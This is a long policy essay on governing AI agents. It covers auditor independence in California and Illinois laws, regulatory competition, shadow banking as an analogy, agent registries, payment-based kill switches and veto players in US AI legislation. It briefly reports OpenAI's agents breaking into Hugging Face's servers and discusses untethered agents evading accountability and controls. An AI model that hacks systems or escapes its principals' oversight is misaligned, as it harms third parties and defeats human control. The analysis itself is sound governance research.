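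A companion law regulates auditors more broadly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may carry out certain AI audits from January 2029. They may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards, but the summary of the final law does not mention this.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train the most computationally demanding models to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include following the developer's own published safety plan. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

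| | Regulatory market | California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer hire someone? | Yes | No | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Who picks? | The developer, among licensed regulators | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | Mainly the developer, through fees | The developer, if it commissions the audit | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | The government would set conflict-of-interest rules | Not for designated organisations | No |
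| Who can withdraw the licence? | The government | The state agency | Nobody, because the Act creates no auditor's licence |

Neither California nor Illinois has created the regulatory market Hadfield proposes, which needs both licensed auditors and a duty on developers to hire them. California will license auditors but does not require developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer. But its audit provisions do not mention California's registry, so an auditor that California had removed could still offer audits in Illinois if it met those requirements.

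In both states, the developer picks and pays the auditor. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, did the same with the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In a field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the measurements. The auditors then reported far more honestly, and the plants reduced their pollution.

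The experiment changed several things at once, so the separate effects of the payment and the rechecking are unknown. Neither California nor Illinois has adopted the random assignment or the central fund. Both states ban paying auditors by result, which removes the most direct incentive for favorable audits, but an auditor that wants the contract again next year still has a reason to please the client.

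Companies can compensate auditors with free access to their models as well as with fees. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* records that OpenAI gave METR free access to its models for this work, worth about $400,000. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. The free access does not mean that METR was lenient, but California's agency will have to decide how much an auditor can accept and remain independent.

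BSA, a trade association for software companies, thinks the scheme is premature. It points out that California has no general requirement for private AI audits and that auditing methods are still developing, so official designation might favour some methods too early. The objection has some weight, although the Illinois duty begins on the date by which California must publish its criteria. Developers will then need auditors, and investors and customers could use the California designation to see which ones the state has examined. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, presents it as a voluntary framework.

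The penalties are modest. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For the smallest developer the audit duty covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. That developer could lose far more if its customers insist on a clean audit and it doesn't have one.

### How strict rules spread

Strict rules can also drive out lax ones. The political scientist David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country and later allowed other states to adopt them, and carmakers could not ignore so large a market.

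Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, described a similar pattern for European rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A jurisdiction's rules spread this way if it has a large market, the ability to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, and it must be cheaper for firms to make one version of a product than several.

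The switching model can include the last condition. Suppose that 40 of the operator's revenue comes from a strict jurisdiction and 60 from lax ones. The operator keeps 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 if it abandons the strict market, and 80 if it follows the strict rules everywhere. It could also run two versions of its agent. If compliance costs are proportional to revenue, it would pay 8 in the strict market and 3 elsewhere, leaving 89 minus the cost of maintaining two versions. The operator would therefore apply the strict rules everywhere only if maintaining two versions cost more than 9.

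How far an AI rule spreads beyond the jurisdiction that adopts it probably depends on what the rule covers. A developer that trains one model for the whole world can test it before release and use the results everywhere, so rules about training and testing should spread easily. But a developer can apply a rule that a person must confirm every order above $1,000 only to customers in one country. Developers can also temporarily withhold a product from a jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not offer its next models for images and text in the European Union, citing unclear regulation there.

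Strict AI rules have recently spread among American states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to adopt much the same law for developers of advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also requires a yearly audit, which the two earlier laws do not. The spread of these laws is evidence against competition in laxity among states, but it does not demonstrate Bradford's market mechanism, because legislators copied each other.

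Illinois also limits developers' choice of regulator. It bars its cities from regulating advanced models, so a developer can't play one city against another. It lets developers comply through federal rules instead of its own only if the federal requirements for audits and incident reporting are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal rules therefore still has these duties, and a breach of the federal rules counts as a breach of the state's.

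### When shopping is useful

Forum shopping can also help people who want stricter rules. Cihon and colleagues list several forms of it in international politics: moving an issue to another body, abandoning a body, creating a new one, and working in several so that they compete. Governments do this to gain influence, or to satisfy voters by sending an issue to a forum that can do little about it.

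Campaigners against landmines used forum shopping to get around a deadlock. When talks in the established forum produced too little, willing governments negotiated a ban elsewhere and signed it in 1997. Activists frustrated by slow talks on autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. But a treaty made this way can lack the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban.

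Cihon and colleagues observe that success in forum shopping usually depends on power. Rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from one United Nations body to another and then into the World Trade Organization, despite protests from poorer countries. Weaker parties can try the same tactic but are less likely to succeed. Leading AI firms sent representatives to an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but did not seem to prioritise United Nations efforts as much. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether forum shopping will help or harm AI governance overall.

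Forum shopping could save a good proposal for AI agents. If no working group at the Model Context Protocol sponsors a standard halt message, its supporters can take it to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A standard adopted there would not bind anyone, but large marketplaces could require it.

### Which effect should win

Competition in laxity should be strongest among marketplaces when the harm falls on outsiders. Operators can easily switch marketplaces, the marketplaces that set the rules depend on fees, and neither buyers nor suppliers have much reason to refuse a careless operator's agent. Competition in laxity should be weaker when the harm falls on a marketplace's own customers, because a marketplace with many unpaid orders will lose its suppliers and may gain by advertising tougher checks.

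Strict rules are more likely to succeed when they govern how developers train and test the largest models. Few firms can build these models, and those firms want access to every large market and would find it expensive to make separate versions. This advantage is smaller for rules about anything that developers can use software to vary from one customer to the next.

Competition among auditors could make audits stricter or laxer. Developers will pay for a demanding auditor if large customers and insurers learn which auditors are demanding, as Lerner and Tirole's theory predicts. Otherwise, developers will prefer the cheapest and most agreeable one. The Illinois reports should provide some evidence from 2028, because each must describe the auditor's methods and any serious departures from the Act. If developers regularly replace their auditors the year after those auditors report such departures,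 competition in laxity has probably begun.

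## Activity outside the regulatory perimeter, and the precedent of shadow banking

The regulatory perimeter separates the firms and activities that a body of rules covers from those it does not. An operator that finds every rule-maker too strict may be able to arrange its business to fall outside all of their perimeters. Financial business has long moved outside such perimeters, and the crisis of 2008 showed how much danger can build up there.

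### How a shadow bank works

An ordinary bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Its depositors can withdraw their money any day, while a mortgage takes decades to repay. The bank keeps only part of the deposits in cash, so it cannot pay most depositors at once, even if all its loans are sound.

Governments reduce this danger by insuring deposits up to a limit, so most depositors have little reason to rush to withdraw their money. The central bank also lends to sound banks that run short of cash. In return, banks accept inspections and must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses first.

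Shadow banking does similar work without this protection. The International Monetary Fund, or IMF (2014), defines it as intermediaries or activities that provide credit outside the regular banking system and therefore lack a formal safety net. Before 2008, a typical chain worked like this:

1. A lender granted mortgages and sold them to a company that existed only to hold them.
2. The company paid for the mortgages by selling commercial paper, which is a short-term IOU, often due within a month or so.
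3. A money market fund bought the IOUs with its investors' money.
4. The investors could withdraw on any day and expected a full dollar for every dollar they had put in.

When its IOUs fell due, the company repaid them by selling new ones. Like a bank, the chain as a whole borrowed from day to day and lent for decades. But the fund's investors had no deposit insurance, and the company could not normally borrow from the central bank. If nobody bought the new IOUs, it had to sell its mortgages quickly at whatever price it could get.

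### Why rules on banks moved lending elsewhere

*The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) explains why such chains grow. A rule that constrains banks puts them at a disadvantage to firms just outside its scope, so business moves to those firms. This movement is a sign that the rule has force, since a rule that didn't constrain banks would give business no reason to move.

The US government capped the interest that banks could pay on savings, and when market rates rose far above the cap in the 1970s, savers moved their money to money market funds, which had no cap. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* says that Merrill Lynch's Cash Management Account alone drew more than $200 billion out of banks within five years. All American money market funds together held only slightly more than that at the end of 1982, so the figure probably describes the whole industry.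 Congress responded in 1982 by letting banks offer competing accounts.

Capital rules had a similar effect. Under the international standard of 1988, a bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company. It needed none if a separate vehicle held the loan and the bank only promised the vehicle credit for less than a year. If shareholders expect a return of 15% and other funding costs 5%, the $8 of capital costs the bank an extra 80 cents a year, or $80 million on $10 billion of loans.

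The bank avoided that cost but kept much of the risk, because it had to lend to the vehicle when nobody else would. Although the loans were off the banks' books, the economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez later found that most of the losses on such vehicles fell on the banks behind them, and few on outside investors.

### A run outside the banks

In early 2007 the American shadow banking system was about as large as the banking system. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, listed its main parts in a speech in June 2008. Vehicles and securities that relied on short-term funding held about $2.2 trillion, one overnight lending market financed another $2.5 trillion, hedge funds held $1.8 trillion, and the five large investment banks held $4 trillion. These add up to $10.5 trillion, compared with about $10 trillion in all the banks. The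 total is only a rough guide because some of the parts overlap.

The Reserve Primary Fund belonged to the firm that had started the first money market fund in the early 1970s. It held about $62 billion, of which $785 million, little more than 1%, was in IOUs from the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman failed on 15 September 2008. By the end of the next day, investors had asked for about $40 billion back, and the fund announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of a dollar.

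Such a small loss can start a run because investors who leave first avoid it, which gives each of them a reason to leave before the rest. If a fund with 100 one-dollar shares loses $2, each share is worth 98 cents. But if the holders of 60 shares redeem them at a full dollar, $38 is left for the other 40 shares, or 95 cents each.

Within days, investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds. The funds stopped buying IOUs, including those that ordinary companies sold to pay wages and suppliers. On 19 September the US Treasury announced a guarantee for money market funds, and the run subsided. The government had to protect an industry that had never paid for that protection or followed the rules for banks.

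Non-banks' share of the world's financial assets rose from 42% in 2008 to 49.5% at the end of 2019, according to Trapanese (2021), in *Non-bank financial intermediation*. The Financial Stability Board, or FSB (2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, put their share at 51% in 2024, or $256.8 trillion. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, while banks' assets grew by 4.7%.

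This total includes pension funds and insurers, most of which do not borrow short to lend long. The FSB's narrower measure covers only non-banks whose lending could cause bank-like trouble. They held $76.3 trillion, which Investment Executive's *Shadow banks outrunning banks’ growth* gives as 15.4% of all financial assets, up from 14.5% a year earlier. Rising asset prices contributed to the growth, so not all of it is an escape from rules. But more than 15 years after the crisis, the FSB still reported severe gaps in the data on private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-banks make directly to companies.

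### Rules for firms and rules for activities

The IMF's definition includes both intermediaries and activities, and regulators can draw the perimeter around either. An entity-based rule applies to a type of firm, such as the rule that banks must hold capital against their loans. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a certain thing, such as the rule that whoever grants a mortgage must check the borrower's income.

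The grid below combines the two and adds a pair of hypothetical AI rules: an entity-based one for large developers and an activity-based one for agents that rank university applicants.

| | Activity that the rules list | Any other activity |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that the rules list | Both rules apply: a bank grants a mortgage; a large developer's agent ranks applicants | Only the entity-based rule applies: a bank lends to a shop; a large developer's agent buys valves |
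| Any other firm | Only the activity-based rule applies: a finance company grants a mortgage; a small firm's agent ranks applicants | Neither rule applies: a fund lends to a shop; a small firm's agent buys valves |

A firm can avoid an entity-based rule by moving the business into a company of another type, as the banks did with their vehicles, or avoid an activity-based rule by changing the product until the description no longer fits. Activity-based rules can also fail to cover dangers that come from combining activities. Owning mortgages is fairly safe, and so is selling 30-day IOUs, but a company that sells the IOUs to pay for the mortgages can suffer a run. A regulator has to look at the whole company to notice this.

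Finadium's *ESRB touts “system-wide” regulation for non-bank risk* reports that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system, therefore wants regulation to cover both firms and activities. That still leaves the bottom right of the grid uncovered, where new products often begin. Goodhart and Lastra (2010) add in *Border Problems* that the border between states is also porous, so a firm may also escape regulation by moving abroad.

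Current AI laws have similar gaps. California and New York place their heaviest duties on large developers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that this approach may miss very capable agents from smaller firms. The EU's AI Act instead reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what the provider intends a system to do. The Act's list of high-risk uses probably does not include buying valves.

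General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users decide what they do. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a provider can keep such an agent out of the high-risk category only by consistently excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same documents indicate that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. This would close a loophole, but the high-risk duties start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

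### Three gaps for agents

The AI Act recognises three main roles: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system, and the deployer, who uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the maker of a tool for agents, such as a program that places orders, is neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act relies mainly on contracts to reach toolmakers, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree with its suppliers on the information and help they will give.

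This contractual duty applies only if the purchasing agent is high-risk, and the Act exempts the makers of most free, open-source tools from it. A faulty tool in a public registry could therefore reach thousands of agents without its maker having any duties under the Act. Laws on product safety or negligence may still apply.

Anyone can run an OpenClaw agent on a home computer and connect it to almost any model. If the model is commercial, its developer can still cut the agent off. But if the owner also runs an open model at home, no developer or cloud provider sees what the agent does, and nobody has issued the agent an identity.

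In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Tyler Cowen and Sonia Pearson call an agent "untethered" when nobody can in practice trace its actions to a legally accountable person or organisation. This can happen because the owner dies or is a shell company, or because agents have passed a task along so many times that the trail is lost. Some people also release agents deliberately. Nobody knows how common untethered agents are or will become.

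Financial regulators supervise firms that trade for others. When a company uses its own agent to move its own money, the law may treat the company as an ordinary customer acting for itself and the agent as mere software.

American deposit law shows how AI agents could cause trouble from outside the regulatory perimeter. It limits the deposits that weaker banks may take from brokers, who move clients' savings to wherever they earn the most, because such deposits leave as quickly as they arrive. The limits apply to the bank rather than the broker, and the law exempts intermediaries whose main purpose is not placing deposits. A general-purpose agent would probably be exempt, and the bank often cannot tell which software sent a transfer order.

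Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits and keeps $15 million in cash. AI agents built on the same model, all instructed to find the best interest rate, move $25 million to a competitor in an afternoon. The bank has to find another $10 million at once. Customers can do this without AI, as they did in March 2023, when they withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day. That bank had suffered real losses, but agents could drain a healthy bank for a slightly better rate elsewhere. A healthy bank could usually borrow from the central bank or raise its own rate, so it would not necessarily fail.

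### How far the comparison holds

As with shadow banks, the operators of AI agents can move activity to where rules are light, but the agents still depend on regulated firms. The shadow-banking vehicles of 2007 needed banks' promises of credit. A purchasing agent needs computing power, a way to pay and suppliers willing to deal with it. Regulators can use this dependence to influence a business they do not supervise. After the financial crisis, they made banks hold more capital against their promises to vehicles, which made the vehicles more expensive to use.

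But it is much easier to start another agent than another fund. A fund needs managers, investors and a reputation, whereas anyone with an agent's files can copy it in minutes. It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Cowen and Pearson describe an agent as a script that repeatedly calls a language model. One script can call several models, and several scripts can call the same model, each with different memories. An inspector who orders "the agent" to stop may not be able to say which scripts or models the order covers.

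An inspector can also examine a fund's assets and debts, although in 2008 many firms that looked well capitalised had large risks that their balance sheets did not show. An agent has no balance sheet because it cannot legally own anything. Its principal's balance sheet, if there is one, gives little idea of how much damage the agent can do. If a firm with $50,000 runs an agent that causes $5 million of damage, the victims can recover at most $50,000, so the firm has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $50,000. Legal scholars call this the judgment-proof problem.

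The remedy also differs. A promise of money stopped the run of 2008 because investors feared losing money. A similar promise could compensate the victims of a rogue agent, but it would not stop the agent. Shadow banking is therefore a better guide to how activity escapes rules than to what a government should do once the harm has begun.

### Registering agents

Hadfield proposes a public register, modeled on company registration, that would link agents to the people or businesses responsible for them. Someone with a claim against a company can find a name and address for legal papers in the register, without having to track down its shareholders. She argues that private registers could settle disputes among their own members but not claims by outsiders, who never agreed to their rules.

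The register would also let the state act against an agent. Everyone who deals with an agent would have a legal duty to check that its registration is valid. If the agent broke the rules, the state could revoke its registration, and lawful businesses would have to turn it away. Hadfield describes this as a form of "off-switch", although revocation ends the agent's ability to trade and leaves the program running. This would stop the purchasing agent from ordering valves, but it would not stop an agent that spreads malicious software, because that agent doesn't need anyone to agree to trade with it.

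Registration also requires a way to count agents. Cowen and Pearson discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib to register digital keys instead of programs. Whatever signs with a given key would act for one legal entity, however many copies or models are involved. This settles what the register should list, and revoking a key would affect every copy that uses it. But owners can lend keys and thieves can steal them, and the proposal assumes a human owner on record, which an untethered agent does not have.

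A principal that loses one registration could also apply for another through a new company. To detect this, the register would have to record who controls each company, and a foreign register might not do so. Hadfield's proposal therefore works best for agents whose principals want to stay in business under their own names.

### Duties on the firms an agent needs

A register has little effect unless other firms refuse unregistered agents. Cowen and Pearson would start with the firms that sell computing power, since no agent can run without it. The law could also make anyone who deals with an unregistered agent liable for what it does. Cowen and Pearson cite the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares such an agent to a ship without a flag, because nobody can force the ship to register but lawful ports can turn it away.

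This works less well when an agent has more firms to try. Suppose an agent needs a cloud provider, a payment company and a marketplace, and each firm independently misses 10% of unregistered agents, the error rate used earlier for layered checks. With only one firm of each kind, 0.1% of unregistered agents get past all three checks. With three of each, about 2% do, because an agent that one firm refuses can try the next. A stolen registration that every firm accepts would get past all the checks.

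Cowen and Pearson concede that agents could also use their own hardware, providers that ignore the law, or people who open accounts for them, so the system would mainly catch "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". The economist James Broughel replies that this is true of most regulation. Criminals forge identity papers to open bank accounts, but governments still require banks to check customers' papers because this makes crime harder. His reply is reasonable for fraud, where stopping most cases is worth a great deal, but weaker for acts so harmful that one success is too many.

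Cowen and Pearson also consider, as a thought experiment, requiring untethered agents to hold money that a court could seize. Such a requirement could bring back the boundary problem. If banks had to hold 80% capital, much of their lending would move to other firms. Similarly, too high a deposit would keep agents off the register. An untethered agent would also have to earn or borrow its deposit before it could register, so it would first have operated outside the system.

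Broughel suggests a small fee on every transaction, collected by payment and cloud companies. At one cent per transaction, an honest business making a thousand transactions would pay $10, while a spammer making ten million would pay $100,000. The fee would deter abuse that depends on volume, but it would hardly affect an agent that steals $5 million in a single transfer.

### Payment systems as a control point

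Payments are easier to supervise than most of what agents do. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Peter Denton points out that payments come in measurable amounts and that most pass through a few large networks that can monitor and block them. He adds that banks and card companies already have to do both to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity.

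He suggests separate, registered wallets for agents. Regulators could limit how much an agent spends or what it buys, require unusual payments to be referred to a person, and prepare to cut agents off in an emergency. These limits would be easy to relax if agents turned out to be safer than expected. A daily cap on the purchasing agent's wallet would have contained the unauthorised orders even if nobody at the company was watching, provided the suppliers wanted payment in advance.

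A spending cap does not prevent small mistakes. Denton mentions a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him, which nearly any limit would have allowed. The payment company, like the marketplace, cannot tell what the principal authorised.

Agents can also avoid the special wallets. An agent that uses its principal's ordinary card looks like a person to the card network. Cowen and Pearson doubt that rules can separate agents from people for long, because each can pay the other to act on its behalf. Agents can also use cryptocurrency, though Denton argues that they will still need to exchange it for ordinary money to buy most things, and regulators can watch the exchanges.

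He goes further and calls the withdrawal of payment access a possible "kill switch", arguing that AI systems without money could not act on a meaningful scale. But cutting off payments would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Controlling payments is a good way to limit what agents buy, but it is a poor substitute for controlling the computers they run on.

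### The power to exclude

These remedies would give cloud, payment and marketplace companies the power to shut a business out of much of the economy. American banks used a similar power under Operation Choke Point, which the Department of Justice began in 2013 and ended in 2017. The department pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel, who supports some duties on intermediaries, thinks the fault lay in the choice of targets. He would accept such duties only if they deal with conduct that nobody defends and the government imposes them openly, by law.

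Even an open and well-aimed law can lead to unfair refusals. Suppose a payment company earns $1 from an order and faces a $10,000 penalty if the agent turns out to be unregistered. On average, it loses money on any order with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of a penalty. It would therefore turn away a group of agents even if 99.9% of them were registered, unless it had a cheap and certain way to identify the rest. New and small businesses would suffer most, because the company knows least about them.

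Some of these companies also compete with the agents they would screen. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it could cite a legal duty to refuse unsafe agents to justify refusing Perplexity's agent.

How much discretion the companies have depends on what the law makes them responsible for. If a payment company only has to check whether an agent is on the public register, it has little, and a principal whose agent is missing can complain to the registry and then go to court. If the company is liable for everything the agent does, it will probably write a stricter list of its own, and a small business left off that list may never find out why.

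## Veto players and the difficulty of imposing new limits

A payment company can decide on its own which agents to refuse. But a limit meant to apply wherever agents trade usually requires several bodies to agree, and any of them may prefer the existing rules. Political scientists call an actor a veto player if the rules cannot change without its consent.

George Tsebelis built a theory on this idea in the 1990s to compare political systems with very different formal institutions. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000), he contrasts Greece, where only parliament has to approve a new law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the president's veto. The more veto players there are and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all prefer to the status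 quo.

### Bargaining over a stricter rule

Suppose a platform, a developer and a state negotiate a common rule on when a person must confirm an agent's purchase. The rule's strictness ranges from 0 (never) to 10 (every time), and the current rule is at 3. Each player has an ideal point, the strictness it would choose alone, and prefers whichever option is closer to that point. A player with an ideal point *x* of 3 or more therefore accepts anything between 3 and 2*x* − 3, because 2*x* − 3 is as far above *x* as 3 is below it.

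| Player | Ideal point | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Developer | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| State | 8 | 3 to 10, the top of the scale |
| Standards body | 3 | Only 3 |

The platform, the developer and the state can agree only on a point between 3 and 5. If the standards body, which is content at 3, must also consent, nothing can change.

Extra veto players do not always make agreement harder. A second developer with an ideal point of 6 would accept anything up to 9, so the other three could still agree on the same points as before. Tsebelis says the existing players "absorb" such a newcomer. But a marketplace with an ideal point of 3.5 would accept nothing above 4, which would cut the range of possible agreements in half.

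The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. If the others can only accept or reject it, the state would propose 5, the strictest rule the platform accepts, while the platform would propose 4, its own ideal. For this reason Tsebelis thinks the US Congress, which writes the bills, has more influence over legislation than the president's prominence suggests.

The evidence broadly supports the theory. In a 1999 study, Tsebelis found that European governments with more veto players passed fewer significant laws. David Mayhew's research on the United States seemed to contradict this. He found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that a Senate minority can use the filibuster to block a bill by prolonging debate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Important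 bills therefore nearly always need votes from both parties, whoever is president.

### The joint-decision trap

A common rule can also stay in force long after most of the people under it have stopped liking it. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) explains this with the European Community's farm policy, which supported farmers by keeping prices far above the world market. The policy produced huge surpluses that had to be stored, destroyed or sold abroad at a loss. The cost rose from almost 12 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) in 1980 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Reform needed the agreement of national governments, including some whose farmers gained from the high prices.

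Scharpf identified two conditions for the trap. Central decisions depend directly on the consent of member governments, and that consent must be unanimous or nearly so. He credits Elinor Ostrom with pointing out how much depends on what happens if talks fail. Before a joint policy exists, failure leaves each government free to act alone. Once the policy exists, failure leaves it in force, even if circumstances have changed and only one government still prefers it.

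The trap is worse when members have given up the right to make their own rules on the subject, because they then cannot act alone if the joint body is unable to decide.

Governments also value their vetoes, so they are reluctant to replace the system that grants them. *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap?* (Scharpf, 2005) analysed the failure of a German commission set up in 2003 to reform the country's federal system. The trap can be escaped, however. Germany's two largest parties formed a coalition in 2005, and a reform passed the following year.

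A rule for agents could become outdated faster than a farm policy. If agents learned to split large orders into small ones that need no confirmation, the rule at 3 would protect people only as well as a rule at 2 used to. The standards body, whose ideal is still 3, would then accept anything up to 4, and so would the other three players. Deadlock can therefore end when conditions get worse, provided the players notice, but the weaker protection may already have led to harm by then.

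### Needing consent and acting alone

A common rule may need the consent of several bodies, but one body can sometimes impose a new limit alone. In the example, the standards body can block a common rule, but the state may still be able to require 8 on its own territory, the developer can require 5 of everyone who uses its model, and the platform can require 4 on its site. An agent subject to all three has to meet the strictest requirement, 8. Four bodies that could not agree to move from 3 can therefore produce a much stricter limit without any agreement.

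That limit applies only within the state's jurisdiction. Abroad, the same agent would face a limit of 5, and an agent that used a different model and platform might still face a limit of only 3. If every layer has to consent, having many layers blocks a common limit, but it doesn't stop any layer from setting its own.

Veto holders can block a new shared rule, but they cannot always stop one authority from acting alone. Adding a halt message to the Model Context Protocol would need the approval of its maintainers, two of whom have a veto, but a marketplace can refuse a suspicious agent without asking them. On the Colorado River, the federal government prepared its own rules because the seven states could not agree on shared ones.

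### Federal and state law in the United States

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois imposed duties on the developers of advanced AI models without needing the consent of Congress or of one another, while a national limit needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president.

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the US Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill requiring advanced AI models sold in the country to have an emergency off-switch, which the companies themselves would control. A single senator's objection blocked the request. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that the requirement might reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. The bill could still go through the ordinary procedure,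 where it would probably need 60 votes.

A more ambitious plan needed more people to agree. Senators from both parties discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test their products. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI (Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). By the end of the month, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

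The same veto players have kept the federal government from overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have created the worse version of Scharpf's trap in the United States, because states would have lost the power to act while Congress still could not agree on national rules.

Tsebelis expected officials and judges to step in when legislators cannot agree, and that is roughly what happened. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such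 power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the original. One level of government can therefore pressure another into loosening its rules, even without the formal power to overturn them.

Trading federal duties for limits on state laws might bring the two sides together. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that combined safety duties for large developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. As a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and that none of the parts that had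 cleared committee had reached a full House vote by mid-September. The safety duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the elections. Trahan then began rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Obernolte had not agreed to this by the end of November. The new majority will still be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. The bill therefore still needs Republican votes, and changes that win over more Democrats could lose them.

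Delay may also make a national rule harder to agree on. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that overriding state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the laws differ. Supporters of each law also have something to defend.

### The White House accord

The government and the leading companies did agree on something that autumn, because it required no legislation. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". As Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it, the one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

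1. technical controls on its models, including controls to keep them from hacking other systems unintentionally;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the controls.

These layers are all inside the company or chosen by it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method.

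In the model's terms, every company could refuse to sign, so the text had to suit the most reluctant signatory. Companies that found even this text too strict, or had other reasons not to sign, could stay out without legal penalty. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a signatory can stop complying without the others' consent, and nobody has central safety control under it.

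The accord could still make a binding rule easier to pass. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility that these will become law. A company that already pays for an outside auditor has less to lose from a law requiring one, so its ideal point may move toward stricter limits.

### Protecting limits that already exist

People who want strict limits may still have good reason to like veto players. If the confirmation rule were already at 8, the platform and the developer would both prefer something looser, but the state would refuse and the rule would stay. Tsebelis takes no side on whether such stability is good. That depends on whether one likes the present rules. Companies may also want assurance that a government cannot rewrite the rules after they have invested.

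A developer can remove a limit on itself when there is no outside veto player, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, which sets the company's own rules for developing dangerous models, previously included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, but Anthropic did not need any rival, regulator or customer to accept that argument before it dropped the pledge.

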